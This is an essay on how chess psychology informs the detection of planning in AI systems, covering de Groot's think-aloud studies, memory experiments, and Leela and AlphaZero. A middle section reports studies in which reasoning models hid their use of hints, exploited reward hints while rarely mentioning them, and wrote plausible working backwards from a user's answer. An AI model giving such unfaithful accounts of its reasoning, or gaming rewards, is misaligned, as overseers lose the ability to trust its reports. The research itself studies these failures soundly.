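# What Human Chess Research Teaches About Detecting Planning in AI

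## What separates planning from pattern recognition in chess?

A chess player can find a move by working out what would follow it, or by recognising a familiar kind of position and recalling what is usually played there. Psychologists have tried to tell these two skills apart since the 1940s. Researchers now face the same problem with neural networks, because some of them play very strong chess with no search program attached.

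*Planning* means choosing an action by working out what possible future actions would lead to and comparing the results. *Pattern recognition* means choosing an action because the present situation resembles stored ones linked to that action, without working out future states. The two are easy to define, but it is much harder to tell which one produced a particular move.

### Why chess

Psychologists have used chess much as geneticists have used the fruit fly, as Gobet and Charness explain in *Expertise in Chess* (2006). Children of four or five can learn the rules, yet computer scientists needed about forty years to build a program that could compete with the best players. Most other fields have no measure of expertise as precise as chess's Elo rating, which is computed from results against other rated players. Masters are rated about 2200, grandmasters about 2500, and the very best players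 above 2800. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the points in their games.

Chess moves are easy to record and grade. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) notes that each move is a discrete choice from a manageable list, averaging about 37 legal moves, and that a computer can grade it. Computers can do this on a very large scale. *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition*, an article in Nautilus, describes a study that compared each move by professional players with the choice of Stockfish 8, a chess engine (a program that searches for the best move). These grades measure how good a move was but don't show how the player chose it.

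### A mate in two

In the position below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's, with N for knight. It is White's turn.

```
8  . . . r . . . k
7  . . . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . N
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . Q . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . q . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White can force checkmate, an attack on the king that no legal move can end. White moves the queen to g8, next to Black's king. The king cannot capture the queen because the knight on h6 guards that square, and it cannot step away because its own pawns are on g7 and h7. Black's only legal move is to take the queen with the rook, which then occupies the king's last free square. White's knight moves to f7 and gives check. No Black piece can capture the knight, and nothing can block a knight's attack, so this is checkmate. Players call it a smothered mate, and the pattern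 has been in chess books since 1497.

A move by one side is a *ply*, so this mate in two takes three plies. The possible continuations form a *search tree*, with the present position at the root, a *node* for every position that could arise, and a branch for every legal move. White has 37 legal moves here, but most players would look closely at only two or three. These are the *candidate moves*, and an obvious way to pick them is to start with the checks. White can give check by moving the queen to g8 or by moving the knight to f7 straight away.

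The immediate knight move wins a rook without losing anything. Black's king has to go to g8, and the knight then captures the rook on d8, uncovering a check from the queen. A planner prefers the queen move only after following both lines and comparing where they end. The best line for both sides is called the *principal variation*. Here it is queen to g8, rook takes queen, knight to f7 mate.

Comparing the ends of lines takes an *evaluation*, a judgement of how good a position is without looking further ahead. The crudest one counts material, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a knight and one for a pawn. White starts this position one point down and is four points up after the knight line. Two plies into the winning line, White has lost the queen, has not yet delivered mate, and is ten points down, so a player who stopped there and counted would reject the best move.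 *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish handled this problem by relying on its raw evaluation only in "quiet" positions and running an extra search wherever captures or checks were still pending.

### Why nobody searches everything

If every position offers *b* moves, looking *d* plies ahead gives *b*<sup>*d*</sup> lines. With four candidate moves per position, four plies give 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 lines and ten plies give 4<sup>10</sup>, a little over a million. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) put the average number of legal moves at roughly 30 per position, which gives 810,000 lines at four plies and about 590 trillion at ten. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second in the 2017 comparison by Silver and colleagues.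 At that speed, searching every line to ten plies would take more than three months for a single move.

People are far slower. Gobet and Charness cite an estimate that moderately skilled players generate about four moves of analysis a minute. At that rate, the small tree with 256 lines, which contains 340 moves, would take nearly an hour and a half. Masters need to consider only three or four plausible moves per position, but this doesn't help much, because four moves at each step of a typical 76-ply game still give 4<sup>76</sup> lines, a number with 46 digits.

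A player can skip some of the tree without risking a worse choice. Once White has found a forced mate, the other 36 first moves don't need to be examined, since none can beat it. Engines use a more general version of this argument, alpha-beta pruning, to skip branches that provably cannot affect the choice. Reducing the search further requires either stopping early and evaluating the position reached, or considering fewer moves, and both risk missing something.

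Looking at fewer moves also makes planning harder to separate from recognition, because skilled players choose the four candidates largely by recognition, before analysing any of them. According to Gobet and Charness, familiar groups of pieces, known as chunks, bring plausible moves to mind and guide the player throughout the look-ahead, at the tenth ply as much as at the first. This reliance on recognition may partly explain why de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker experts without looking further ahead.

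### Three ways to find the queen move

Suppose three players are shown the position and all of them play the queen to g8.

A club player who learned the smothered mate from a book can find the queen sacrifice by pattern recognition. The player has learned to give up the queen when the opposing king is in the corner behind its pawns, the knight is on h6, and the queen has a clear diagonal to g8. When that position appears, the player makes the move at once without working out what follows, even the knight's final jump.

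A chess engine does *explicit search*, meaning a separate procedure generates future positions one by one and compares them. It would find the mate even if no one had ever played it before. A person who calculates "I go there, he takes, I go there" is doing something close to this in their head.

The remaining player is a neural network that receives the position and outputs a move in a single pass of computation, with no engine attached. It could be doing what the club player does, or it could have acquired *learned look-ahead*, which is computation about future moves that the network learned in training and carries out internally. In that case, some part of its internal activity would represent the knight's arrival on f7, and its choice of the queen move would depend on that activity.

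*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) argues that this does happen in at least one strong network. In its main example, which has the same structure as the mate above, a knight sacrifices itself on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. The paper distinguishes look-ahead, which can follow a single line of play, from search, which compares several, and it does not test whether the network compares lines. By the definition of planning given earlier, a network that follows a single line has only part of what planning requires.

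From the outside the three players are identical. They were given the same position and they made the same excellent move.

### How AlphaZero and Leela are built

Most of the networks discussed here come from one family of systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source project that re-creates and extends AlphaZero. Both combine a neural network with search.

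For a position *s* the network computes

(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*),

where θ stands for the network's weights, **p** gives a probability to each move, and *v* estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that produces **p** is the *policy network* and the part that produces *v* is the *value network*, although in AlphaZero and Leela they share most of their machinery.

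The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position. At each node it favours moves with a high policy probability, good values so far, and few visits. When a walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search carries that value back up the path. After hundreds of walks, the engine plays the move with the most visits (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The search can override the network's initial ranking of moves, typically when a promising move turns out to allow a strong reply or an unobvious one leads to a better position (*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, 2026).

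AlphaZero's policy proposes moves at every node of the search, roughly as chunks suggest moves to a grandmaster. This is how AlphaZero could beat Stockfish in 2017 while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

Training then feeds the search's conclusions back into the network. Silver and colleagues adjust the weights to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**<sup>⊤</sup> log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

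Here *z* is the final result of the game, and **π** contains the search's probability for each move, based on how often the search visited it. The first term grows as the value estimate gets further from the result. The middle term grows when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search favoured. The last term penalises large weights.

In the mate in two, suppose an early network gives the queen sacrifice a probability of 3 per cent and the greedy knight check 50 per cent. The search finds the mate and gives the queen move 570 of its 600 visits, so the move's entry in **π** is 0.95. That move then contributes −0.95 × ln 0.03, or about 3.3, to the loss. If training raises the policy's probability for the move to 90 per cent, the contribution falls to 0.1. The next time such a position comes up, the network plays the queen to g8 without any search.

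Current Leela networks also learn from search results, but the searches were run by earlier networks. The network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) was trained on stored games that an earlier Leela network had played with 600 nodes of search per move. The network that Jenner and colleagues examined also learned from an earlier model's search results.

### Storing the products of planning

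Ruoss and colleagues call the outcome "amortized planning", meaning that the search happens once, during training, and the network later uses the results without searching again. They trained a network on about 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such systems because nobody has tested them in slow games.

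Adding search back still helps a great deal. In that tournament, AlphaZero's policy scored 1777 alone and 2470 with 400 search simulations per move, and Leela's went from 2292 to 2858. The best network in *Chessformer* reaches 2374 when it plays its top-ranked move and 2466 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. The second method is already explicit search one ply deep, although papers in this field sometimes call it "searchless".

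The loss depends only on how well **p** matches the search's output, not on how the network computes **p**. A network that plays at 2374 from a single pass could therefore have stored an enormous number of patterns, each tagged with the move that some past search had recommended. It would then have the results of planning without doing any planning itself. Or it could have learned to work out future moves internally.

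Memorising positions cannot plausibly explain the puzzle results of Ruoss and colleagues. Their largest network solved over 95 per cent of the test puzzles, but only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. They take results like this as a reason to see large networks as approximating algorithms and not as "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. That seems too quick, because recognising a pattern doesn't require matching the whole board. A club player knows the smothered mate wherever the other pieces stand, and a network with enough fine-grained patterns would cope with new boards too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the same network may have learned to look ahead. Strong play on unseen positions is consistent with either explanation.

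Weak play would not rule out planning, either. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Leela's policy learns from visit counts, which are a noisy guide to the best move for a player who gets no search afterwards. They describe the policy as a distilled approximation of the search and "not the search itself". Its mistakes when it plays without search may come from this mismatch, which would make them weak evidence about whether it looks ahead. Puzzle-solving can also improve while playing strength falls. A version they trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points.

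### What an experiment has to change

One good move cannot show whether a player used recognition, learned look-ahead or explicit search, and a thousand good moves of the same kind may not either. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the conditions in a way that affects the three differently.

If Black's queen in the mate in two starts on b7 instead of b2, the position near the king looks the same, but the queen now guards f7 along the seventh rank. After the queen sacrifice and the knight check, Black captures the knight, and White has lost a queen and a knight for nothing. An engine finds this capture at the fourth ply and rejects the sacrifice. A club player who judges only by the pieces around the king plays it anyway. A network with learned look-ahead should avoid the sacrifice, provided its internal computation reaches the fourth ply.

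A better-schooled club player may pass even this test without calculating, having learned the pattern along with the condition that no enemy piece guards f7. An experimenter can address this by using positions too strange for any learned pattern to fit, or by giving players too little time to calculate. Time limits are little use with a network that computes every move in one pass of fixed length. For such a network, the experimenter has to disturb whatever internal activity represents the knight on f7 and check whether the queen still goes to g8.

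## What do players and language models reveal when they explain their thinking?

The simplest way to find out how people choose a chess move is to have them think aloud while choosing it. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and active international player, did this with some of the world's best players between 1938 and 1943. He found that grandmasters choose better moves than weaker players without looking further ahead, which became one of the best-known results in the study of expertise. Similarly, many language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write out their reasoning before they answer. How much we can learn from what a person or model says depends on how closely it matches the process that produced the choice.

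### De Groot's experiment

De Groot's *Thought and choice in chess* (1965), the English edition of a 1946 dissertation, reports on tests of six grandmasters, four masters, two Dutch women's champions, five "experts" (strong amateurs a class below master) and five weaker club players. The grandmasters included the world champion Alexander Alekhine and his predecessor Max Euwe. De Groot tested some of the players during a tournament in 1938 and others on the ships that carried chess teams to Buenos Aires and back in 1939.

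De Groot gave each player an unfamiliar position and asked them to choose a move as if in a tournament, while voicing "everything that comes into your head regardless of its correctness". He had no tape recorder and wrote everything down by hand, so the players had to name squares instead of muttering "he takes, I take". A session ended only when the player made a move on the board, because quite a few announced a move and then kept thinking.

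The famous comparison comes from a position he called A, which arose in a game he had played in 1936. He gave it to 19 players. White is to move, and capital letters again stand for White's pieces.

```
8  . . r . . r k .
7  p p . . b p . p
6  . q b . p n p .
5  . . . n N . B .
4  . . . P . . . .
3  P . N Q . . . .
2  B P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . R K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's best move is to take the knight on d5 with the bishop on a2. If Black's other knight recaptures, White's knight takes it, attacking both the queen and the bishop on e7, and White wins a piece. If the bishop on c6 recaptures, White trades pieces and then plays a knight to d7, winning a rook for a knight. Black therefore has to recapture with the pawn, which blocks in the bishop on c6 and leaves the knight on f6 vulnerable. De Groot worked out a forced win from there, but a player doesn't need to see it to choose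 the right move. The hard part for weaker players was thinking of giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, and many never mentioned it.

Paul Keres, one of the grandmasters, took six minutes. He began by asking who was better and found it difficult to say. Then he asked what he could capture. He dismissed bishop to h6 followed by a capture on f7. Next he considered taking the bishop on c6 with his knight and followed that line for five plies: knight takes bishop, pawn takes knight, bishop takes knight, pawn takes bishop, queen to f3. The line seemed to win a piece.

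After a pause, the player noticed that Black was attacking his b-pawn and considered taking on d5 with the bishop immediately. "Nothing special," he said, but he still calculated all three recaptures. If Black recaptured with the pawn, he would move his queen to f3, Black would defend with king to g7, and he would play knight to g4, which he thought would probably win. He then said that White would win and played the capture.

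De Groot quantified such a transcript (a *protocol*) by counting what the player had mentioned. Keres considered three first moves, and his longest line ran to five plies. Counting both sides, he mentioned 22 moves, or 3.7 a minute. Later researchers draw the moves mentioned as a search tree and count its nodes.

De Groot admitted that several of these counts depended on his judgement of where the main part of the thinking began. Node counts can also be much larger than the number of different positions, because players repeatedly go back over the same lines. An international master in Campitelli's thesis *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003) visited 385 nodes in one endgame, but only 160 remained after Campitelli removed the repeats.

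The averages for five of the grandmasters and the five experts on position A were as follows.

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| De Groot's rating of each player's choice | 9, 9, 7, 9, 9 | 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 |

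Four of the five grandmasters played the winning capture, and none of the experts did. The two groups barely differed in how much they searched, and the small gap in moves mentioned is largely due to Euwe, who mentioned 76.

One expert spent 22 minutes on the position and looked ten plies ahead, as far as any of the grandmasters did. He kept returning to the winning capture and said "I don't know why I cling so to" it, but he finally played the bishop back to b1 instead. Something about the position drew him to the right move, but he couldn't work out by calculation why it was right.

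De Groot concluded that the grandmaster's advantage lies in experience. A grandmaster sees at once what the position is about, so the lines he calculates are more relevant, and he judges their final positions more accurately. This suggests that recognition is important, but the grandmasters also planned. All five in the study worked out future moves and compared the results, which is planning by any reasonable definition, although the amount of planning didn't distinguish them from the experts.

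### Do better players really search no deeper?

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who thought search mattered more than de Groot's results suggested, objected in 1985 that five players per group were too few to reveal a difference. The data support his objection. The grandmasters' longest lines ran to 5, 5, 7, 10 and 7 plies, and the experts' to 10, 4, 3, 7 and 9. The averages differ by only 0.2 plies, but the scores vary so much that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends nearly four plies either way. In a 1981 study by Neil Charness, the longest line grew by about 1.5 plies for every 200 rating points. At that rate, players 400 points apart would differ by about three plies, which de Groot could easily have missed.

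De Groot's players also covered a narrow range of skill. Three of his five experts won the Amsterdam championship in the 1930s. He never included novices, yet Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Expert and "Novice" Problem Solving Strategies in Chess* (2008), found that authors regularly cite him as showing that experts and novices search alike. When Bilalić and colleagues gave his problem to both groups, they searched in clearly different ways. Even specialists have described his players loosely. Charness, in *The impact of chess research on cognitive science* (1992), wrote that grandmasters "did not think more deeply than club players".

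Gobet reported a larger replication in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998). He gave position A to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels, and tape-recorded them.

| Level (Elo rating) | Average depth, in plies | Nodes visited | First moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 5.0 | 58.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 4.6 | 58.3 | 4.8 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 3.7 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
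| Class B (1600–1800) | 2.9 | 33.9 | 4.8 |

Average search depth increased with skill by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points, close to the 0.5 that Charness found in 1981. But the number of nodes and the length of the longest line did not differ reliably between skill levels, and the longest line, 23 plies, came from a class A player. Depth explained about 19 per cent of the variation in the quality of chosen moves. Masters also considered fewer first moves than class A players, as one would expect if recognition had already narrowed the choice.

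Both sides were partly right, because search depth increases with skill, but only slightly. The difference between neighbouring levels is tiny. Masters looked 0.4 plies further than experts on average, which is too small a difference for a study with five players in each group to detect reliably.

The pattern is less clear among the strongest players. Gobet and Charness describe a study in which Charness followed one Canadian player for nine years, as the player's rating rose from about 1600 to 2300. At 0.6 plies per 200 points, his average search depth should have grown by about two plies, but Charness found no significant increase. The study covers only one player, though it avoids the problem of comparing different people.

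Pertti Saariluoma's results from 1990 suggest that the strongest players search less than masters do. Gobet reports that in tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, masters rated around 2200 searched 52 nodes to an average depth of 5.1 moves, while the international master and grandmaster searched 23 nodes to an average depth of 3.6 moves. The stronger players may have searched less simply because the problems were easier for them and they could stop once they saw the answer.

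Campitelli and Gobet (2004) chose complex positions that weren't easy even for strong players, and found that search depth, search speed and number of nodes all rose strongly with skill. Their strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times higher than those in earlier studies.

In his thesis, Campitelli gave four players up to half an hour on each of three hard positions, two of which had a single solution that required looking far ahead. The grandmaster visited an average of 370 nodes per position, the international master 405, the expert 153 and the class B player 88. Their average search depths, in the same order, were 13.8, 10.5, 7.4 and 2.8 plies. In one position the grandmaster followed a line for 39 plies.

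De Groot had used the remaining position, and Campitelli kept his original instructions for it. In the 1930s Euwe had spent seven minutes on it and visited 25 nodes, and the grandmaster Savielly Tartakower 15 minutes and 45 nodes. Campitelli's grandmaster and international master used their full 30 minutes and visited 310 and 374 nodes. They thought for longer, but they also visited about three times as many nodes per minute.

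Effort may be part of the explanation. De Groot noticed that his grandmasters rarely concentrated for more than five or ten minutes, since nothing was at stake. Alekhine ended one session by saying what he would play "in case of time pressure", which suggests he would have kept thinking in a real game. Some of the weaker amateurs treated the session as an exam and tried too hard. Both tendencies would make any real difference in search between the groups look smaller.

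Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's experiment for its seventieth anniversary, with six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players each thinking aloud over two positions. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) reports that the grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and that players of all levels searched substantially faster than those in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still agreed with de Groot's overall conclusion that pattern recognition explains skill better than search does.

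I don't think these studies contradict each other as much as their summaries suggest.

They differ mostly in how much the position rewards looking ahead. Position A takes only nine plies to solve, by Campitelli's count, and a player who understands it can stop well before that. In harder positions, players use search ability that easier ones don't require. This makes planning hard to diagnose from depth alone, because a player may search shallowly either from being unable to look further or from having no need to.

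### When can a spoken report be trusted?

All of these counts depend on the assumption that what players say resembles what they think. North American psychologists long doubted this, and Charness credits Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's 1984 book *Protocol Analysis* with making the use of verbal reports respectable.

Ericsson and Simon argue that how well people report their thinking depends on when they speak and what the experimenter asks. People can report the thoughts that currently occupy their attention. Saying these aloud as they come (a *concurrent* report) slows the thinking but should not change its course. Asking people to explain *why* they are doing something can change its course, because they have to look for reasons they might not otherwise have considered. A *retrospective* report, given after the task, can be accurate if the task lasted a few seconds and the question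 comes immediately. After a longer task, people forget steps and fill the gaps with what they suppose they must have thought.

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 comparisons of people who talked during a task and people who worked silently, to test whether reporting thoughts changes performance. Plain thinking aloud had no measurable effect on how well people did, but they took longer. Asking them for explanations changed their performance, usually for the better.

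De Groot's players mostly fit this account. They complained that talking slowed them down. But de Groot also suspected that talking made them organise their thoughts more than usual, and it suited some players better than others. Euwe, a systematic thinker, was hardly bothered and produced long, readable protocols. Salo Flohr found it very difficult and kept lapsing into silence. Anyone who simply counted nodes would take those silences for an absence of search. Alekhine gave little more than a summary. Tartakower was a chess journalist, and de Groot thought the start of one of his protocols owed more to a search for nice phrases than to the problem on the board.

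The classic warning about retrospective reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly all of them denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation come up with a plausible cause for their choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the real one.

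The shoppers' answers show that people can sincerely give the wrong reasons for a choice when its cause never reached their attention. This doesn't directly undermine de Groot's protocols, because the shoppers weren't thinking aloud as his players were.

Recognition in chess is a process of this kind. When a familiar pattern brings a move to mind, the player notices only the move and has no intermediate steps to describe. In a separate experiment, de Groot showed Euwe a position for five seconds, and Euwe reported seeing one move, the only one that won. De Groot wrote that such moves "pop up of their own accord". The expert who couldn't say why he clung to the capture on d5 was giving an accurate but incomplete report.

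Thinking aloud can therefore record planning in detail, but it shows recognition only as a move or judgement that the player gives without an argument. Keres's protocol contains both. He calculated several lines, but they stopped well short of a forced win, and de Groot thought his closing statement that White would win must have come from intuition.

Protocols also don't always alternate between the two sides' moves, as a search tree does. Gobet and Charness cite two studies in which 10 to 12 per cent of the moves in players' analyses were "null moves", where the player skips one side's turn. Someone who says "knight there, then queen there, then mate" is thinking about a plan and leaving out the opponent's replies for the moment.

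Other errors are plain mistakes. In position A, Flohr rejected the winning capture and took the bishop on c6 with his knight, partly because of a line that ended with a knight jumping to d7. But Black had already captured that knight at the second ply. De Groot says Flohr noticed the mistake later and probably hoped the experimenter wouldn't. The move he chose was still good. The impossible line does seem to have influenced his choice, so an invalid explanation can still be an honest record of how someone decided.

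### What language models leave out

A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned, mostly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write a long passage of working before its final answer. This passage, called the *chain of thought*, resembles a concurrent protocol. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards the answer, and the text only has to help produce that answer or at least not interfere.

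Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a method similar to the stockings experiment. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, while others were more troubling, such as a message implying that the model had obtained the answer key without permission. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

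Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful passages tended to be longer than the faithful ones, with elaborate arguments for the answer the hint had supplied.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 per cent of the questions, yet in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

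These numbers measure omission under special conditions, since a model can copy a letter from a hint without writing out any reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models under more ordinary conditions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place lies south of another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of bias in 13 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had left out most hints but almost never contradicted itself here, so "faithfulness" is not a single quantity.

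Examining a model's internal computations can show what its written explanation leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced these computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the one. This is the kind of retrospective report Nisbett and Wilson described. The model gave a plausible account of how people add, which it had learned from text that people wrote.

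In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation it couldn't do, involving the cosine of a large number, and an answer that the user claimed to have found. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation and reached the user's answer. But the researchers could see inside the model that it had worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

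### Reasoning that does work

The cosine example can look much like a long multiplication written out on paper. But the answer to the multiplication depends on the written steps, and someone who couldn't write them down might be unable to finish. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues call text that justifies an answer the model would have given anyway "rationalization", and text the model needs in order to reach the answer "computation".

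Researchers can test whether a language model relies on its written reasoning by altering the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered version. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the model probably didn't rely on it. The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions. Larger models often relied on the text less, presumably because they could do more of the reasoning without writing it out.

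Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier hint experiments but made the task harder, with hints that a model could use only after several steps of working. The models then had to write the steps out, which made the hint's influence visible. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), likewise found that longer chains of thought generally made it easier to tell what a model was doing.

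This somewhat softens the result of Chen and colleagues. A model may well hide, or simply never write, an influence that takes no effort to act on, but it would have a harder time leaving out a long calculation that it can't do without writing out the steps. How much a model can calculate without writing is uncertain and varies between models. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and their percentages may not hold for later ones.

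### Checking a chess explanation

Chess is useful for studying written reasoning because a program can check nearly every claim. It can test whether each move in a line is legal, whether the pieces are on the squares described, and whether the final evaluation matches an engine's. It can also check whether the model then plays the move it recommended.

A language model can play chess well even when its written reasoning doesn't match its moves. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu trained a language model on chess in different ways and then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The model played strongest when its early training consisted of predicting the best move directly, but its written reasoning became inconsistent with the moves it chose. When the early training consisted of sequences of several moves, the model played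 about as well and its reasoning matched its moves.

In the mate in two from the previous section, White gives up the queen on g8 and mates with the knight on f7. If a language model writes out this line and plays the queen move, the line is legal, the evaluation is correct, and the move agrees with the analysis. But this is a textbook pattern, so the model could have recalled the explanation along with the move.

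An experimenter could again put Black's queen on b7, where it guards f7. A model that still announces mate has recited the line without checking it. If the model writes that the queen can now take the knight, and plays something else, the case for planning is stronger. The experimenter could then edit the text, for instance by deleting the queen's capture, and let the model continue. If the model switches back to the sacrifice, its choice depended on what it had written about Black's reply.

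The clearest evidence of planning in the full sense would be a chain of thought that follows two or more lines in an unfamiliar position and compares the final positions, leading to a move that changes when someone alters one of those final positions. Mistakes in some of the lines, like Flohr's, would not matter much, but a model that keeps moving pieces it no longer has will plan poorly.

A negative result is much harder to interpret. If altering the text makes no difference, the model may have recognised the move, or it may have worked out the consequences internally without relying on the text. Both possibilities also remain open when a model gives no explanation. Leela plays excellent chess but produces no text, so researchers have to find any look-ahead by other means.

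## What do memory tests and unfamiliar positions reveal?

Memory tests can reveal what players have stored even when the players say nothing. De Groot also gave his players a memory test, and it separated strong players from weaker ones far more clearly than the depth of their search did. The test became central evidence that chess skill depends on recognising patterns. Psychologists later added a control in which the pieces were placed at random. AI researchers now use similar boards to test how well a model plays without familiar patterns to rely on.

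### The recall experiment

In a memory test, the experimenter shows the player a position from a game they haven't seen, then hides it after a few seconds. The player rebuilds the position on an empty board, and the experimenter counts the pieces on the right squares. De Groot showed positions for 2 to 15 seconds, and his best players remembered far more than the others.

To find out whether strong players simply have better memories, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a class A player and a novice in 1973 on both game positions and random boards. The master's large advantage on game positions almost disappeared on the random boards, according to Gobet and Charness. In 1978, Chi found that children who played chess remembered chess positions better than adults who didn't play, but the adults remembered digits better.

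Stronger players usually remember slightly more than weaker players even on random boards. Gobet and Simon found this in 1996 when they reviewed the later studies, most of which were too small to detect the difference reliably. The advantage appears whether players look at the board for one second or sixty. This is probably because a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them.

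### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon explained these results with *chunks*, small familiar groups of pieces that a player has stored in long-term memory. To find where one chunk ends and the next begins, they had players copy a position that stayed in view. Two pieces probably belonged to the same chunk if a player put them down within two seconds of each other and the pieces were related, for example by one defending the other.

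In this theory, short-term memory holds about seven chunks, and learning a new one takes about eight seconds. A novice who remembers pieces one at a time can hold only about seven pieces. A master whose chunks average three or four pieces can hold nearly all of a 25-piece position, unless the pieces are scattered, which breaks up the chunks. A chunk can bring to mind a plan or a judgement about who is better, as well as suggest moves.

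Holding, who had criticised de Groot's small sample, also criticised this theory. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, accept two of his objections. First, players still remember a position well if they do a distracting task before rebuilding it, even though the distraction should have cleared short-term memory and five seconds is too short to store even one new chunk in long-term memory. Second, chunks of six or seven pieces are too small to explain how masters talk about whole positions.

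The chunks measured in the 1973 experiment were small partly because players picked up the pieces by hand, and a hand can hold only a few at once. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces.

Holding also thought that players needed far fewer chunks than Simon's estimate of 10,000 to 100,000, because one chunk could cover the same pattern anywhere on the board. But recall gets worse when experimenters swap quarters of the board or show a position in mirror image. Players seem to store where a pattern occurs as well as its shape, so they may not recognize a familiar pattern when it is moved.

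Gobet and Simon revised the theory by adding *templates*. A template is a chunk that has grown through frequent use into a fixed core with slots for details that vary. For a common opening, the core might be the pawns and the castled king, with a slot for the square of one bishop. Filling a slot is much faster than learning a new chunk, which explains how players can store a position in long-term memory within seconds. CHREST, a computer program based on the theory, learns chunks and templates from masters' games and reproduces many of the recall results, including the small advantage on random boards. It needs at least 300,000 chunks to match a grandmaster's recall.

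Lane and Chang (2018), in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, argue that higher-level knowledge of the game helps people remember positions, in addition to familiar patterns. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* points out that such knowledge is a poor explanation for stronger players' small advantage on random boards, which contain no high-level structure. But it may still help people remember real positions.

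### Recognition inside a search

A theory of memory doesn't explain how a player chooses a move. Gobet connected memory to move choice in SEARCH, a computer model presented in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997). The model estimates how deeply and how quickly someone with a given number of chunks would search, but it doesn't play chess.

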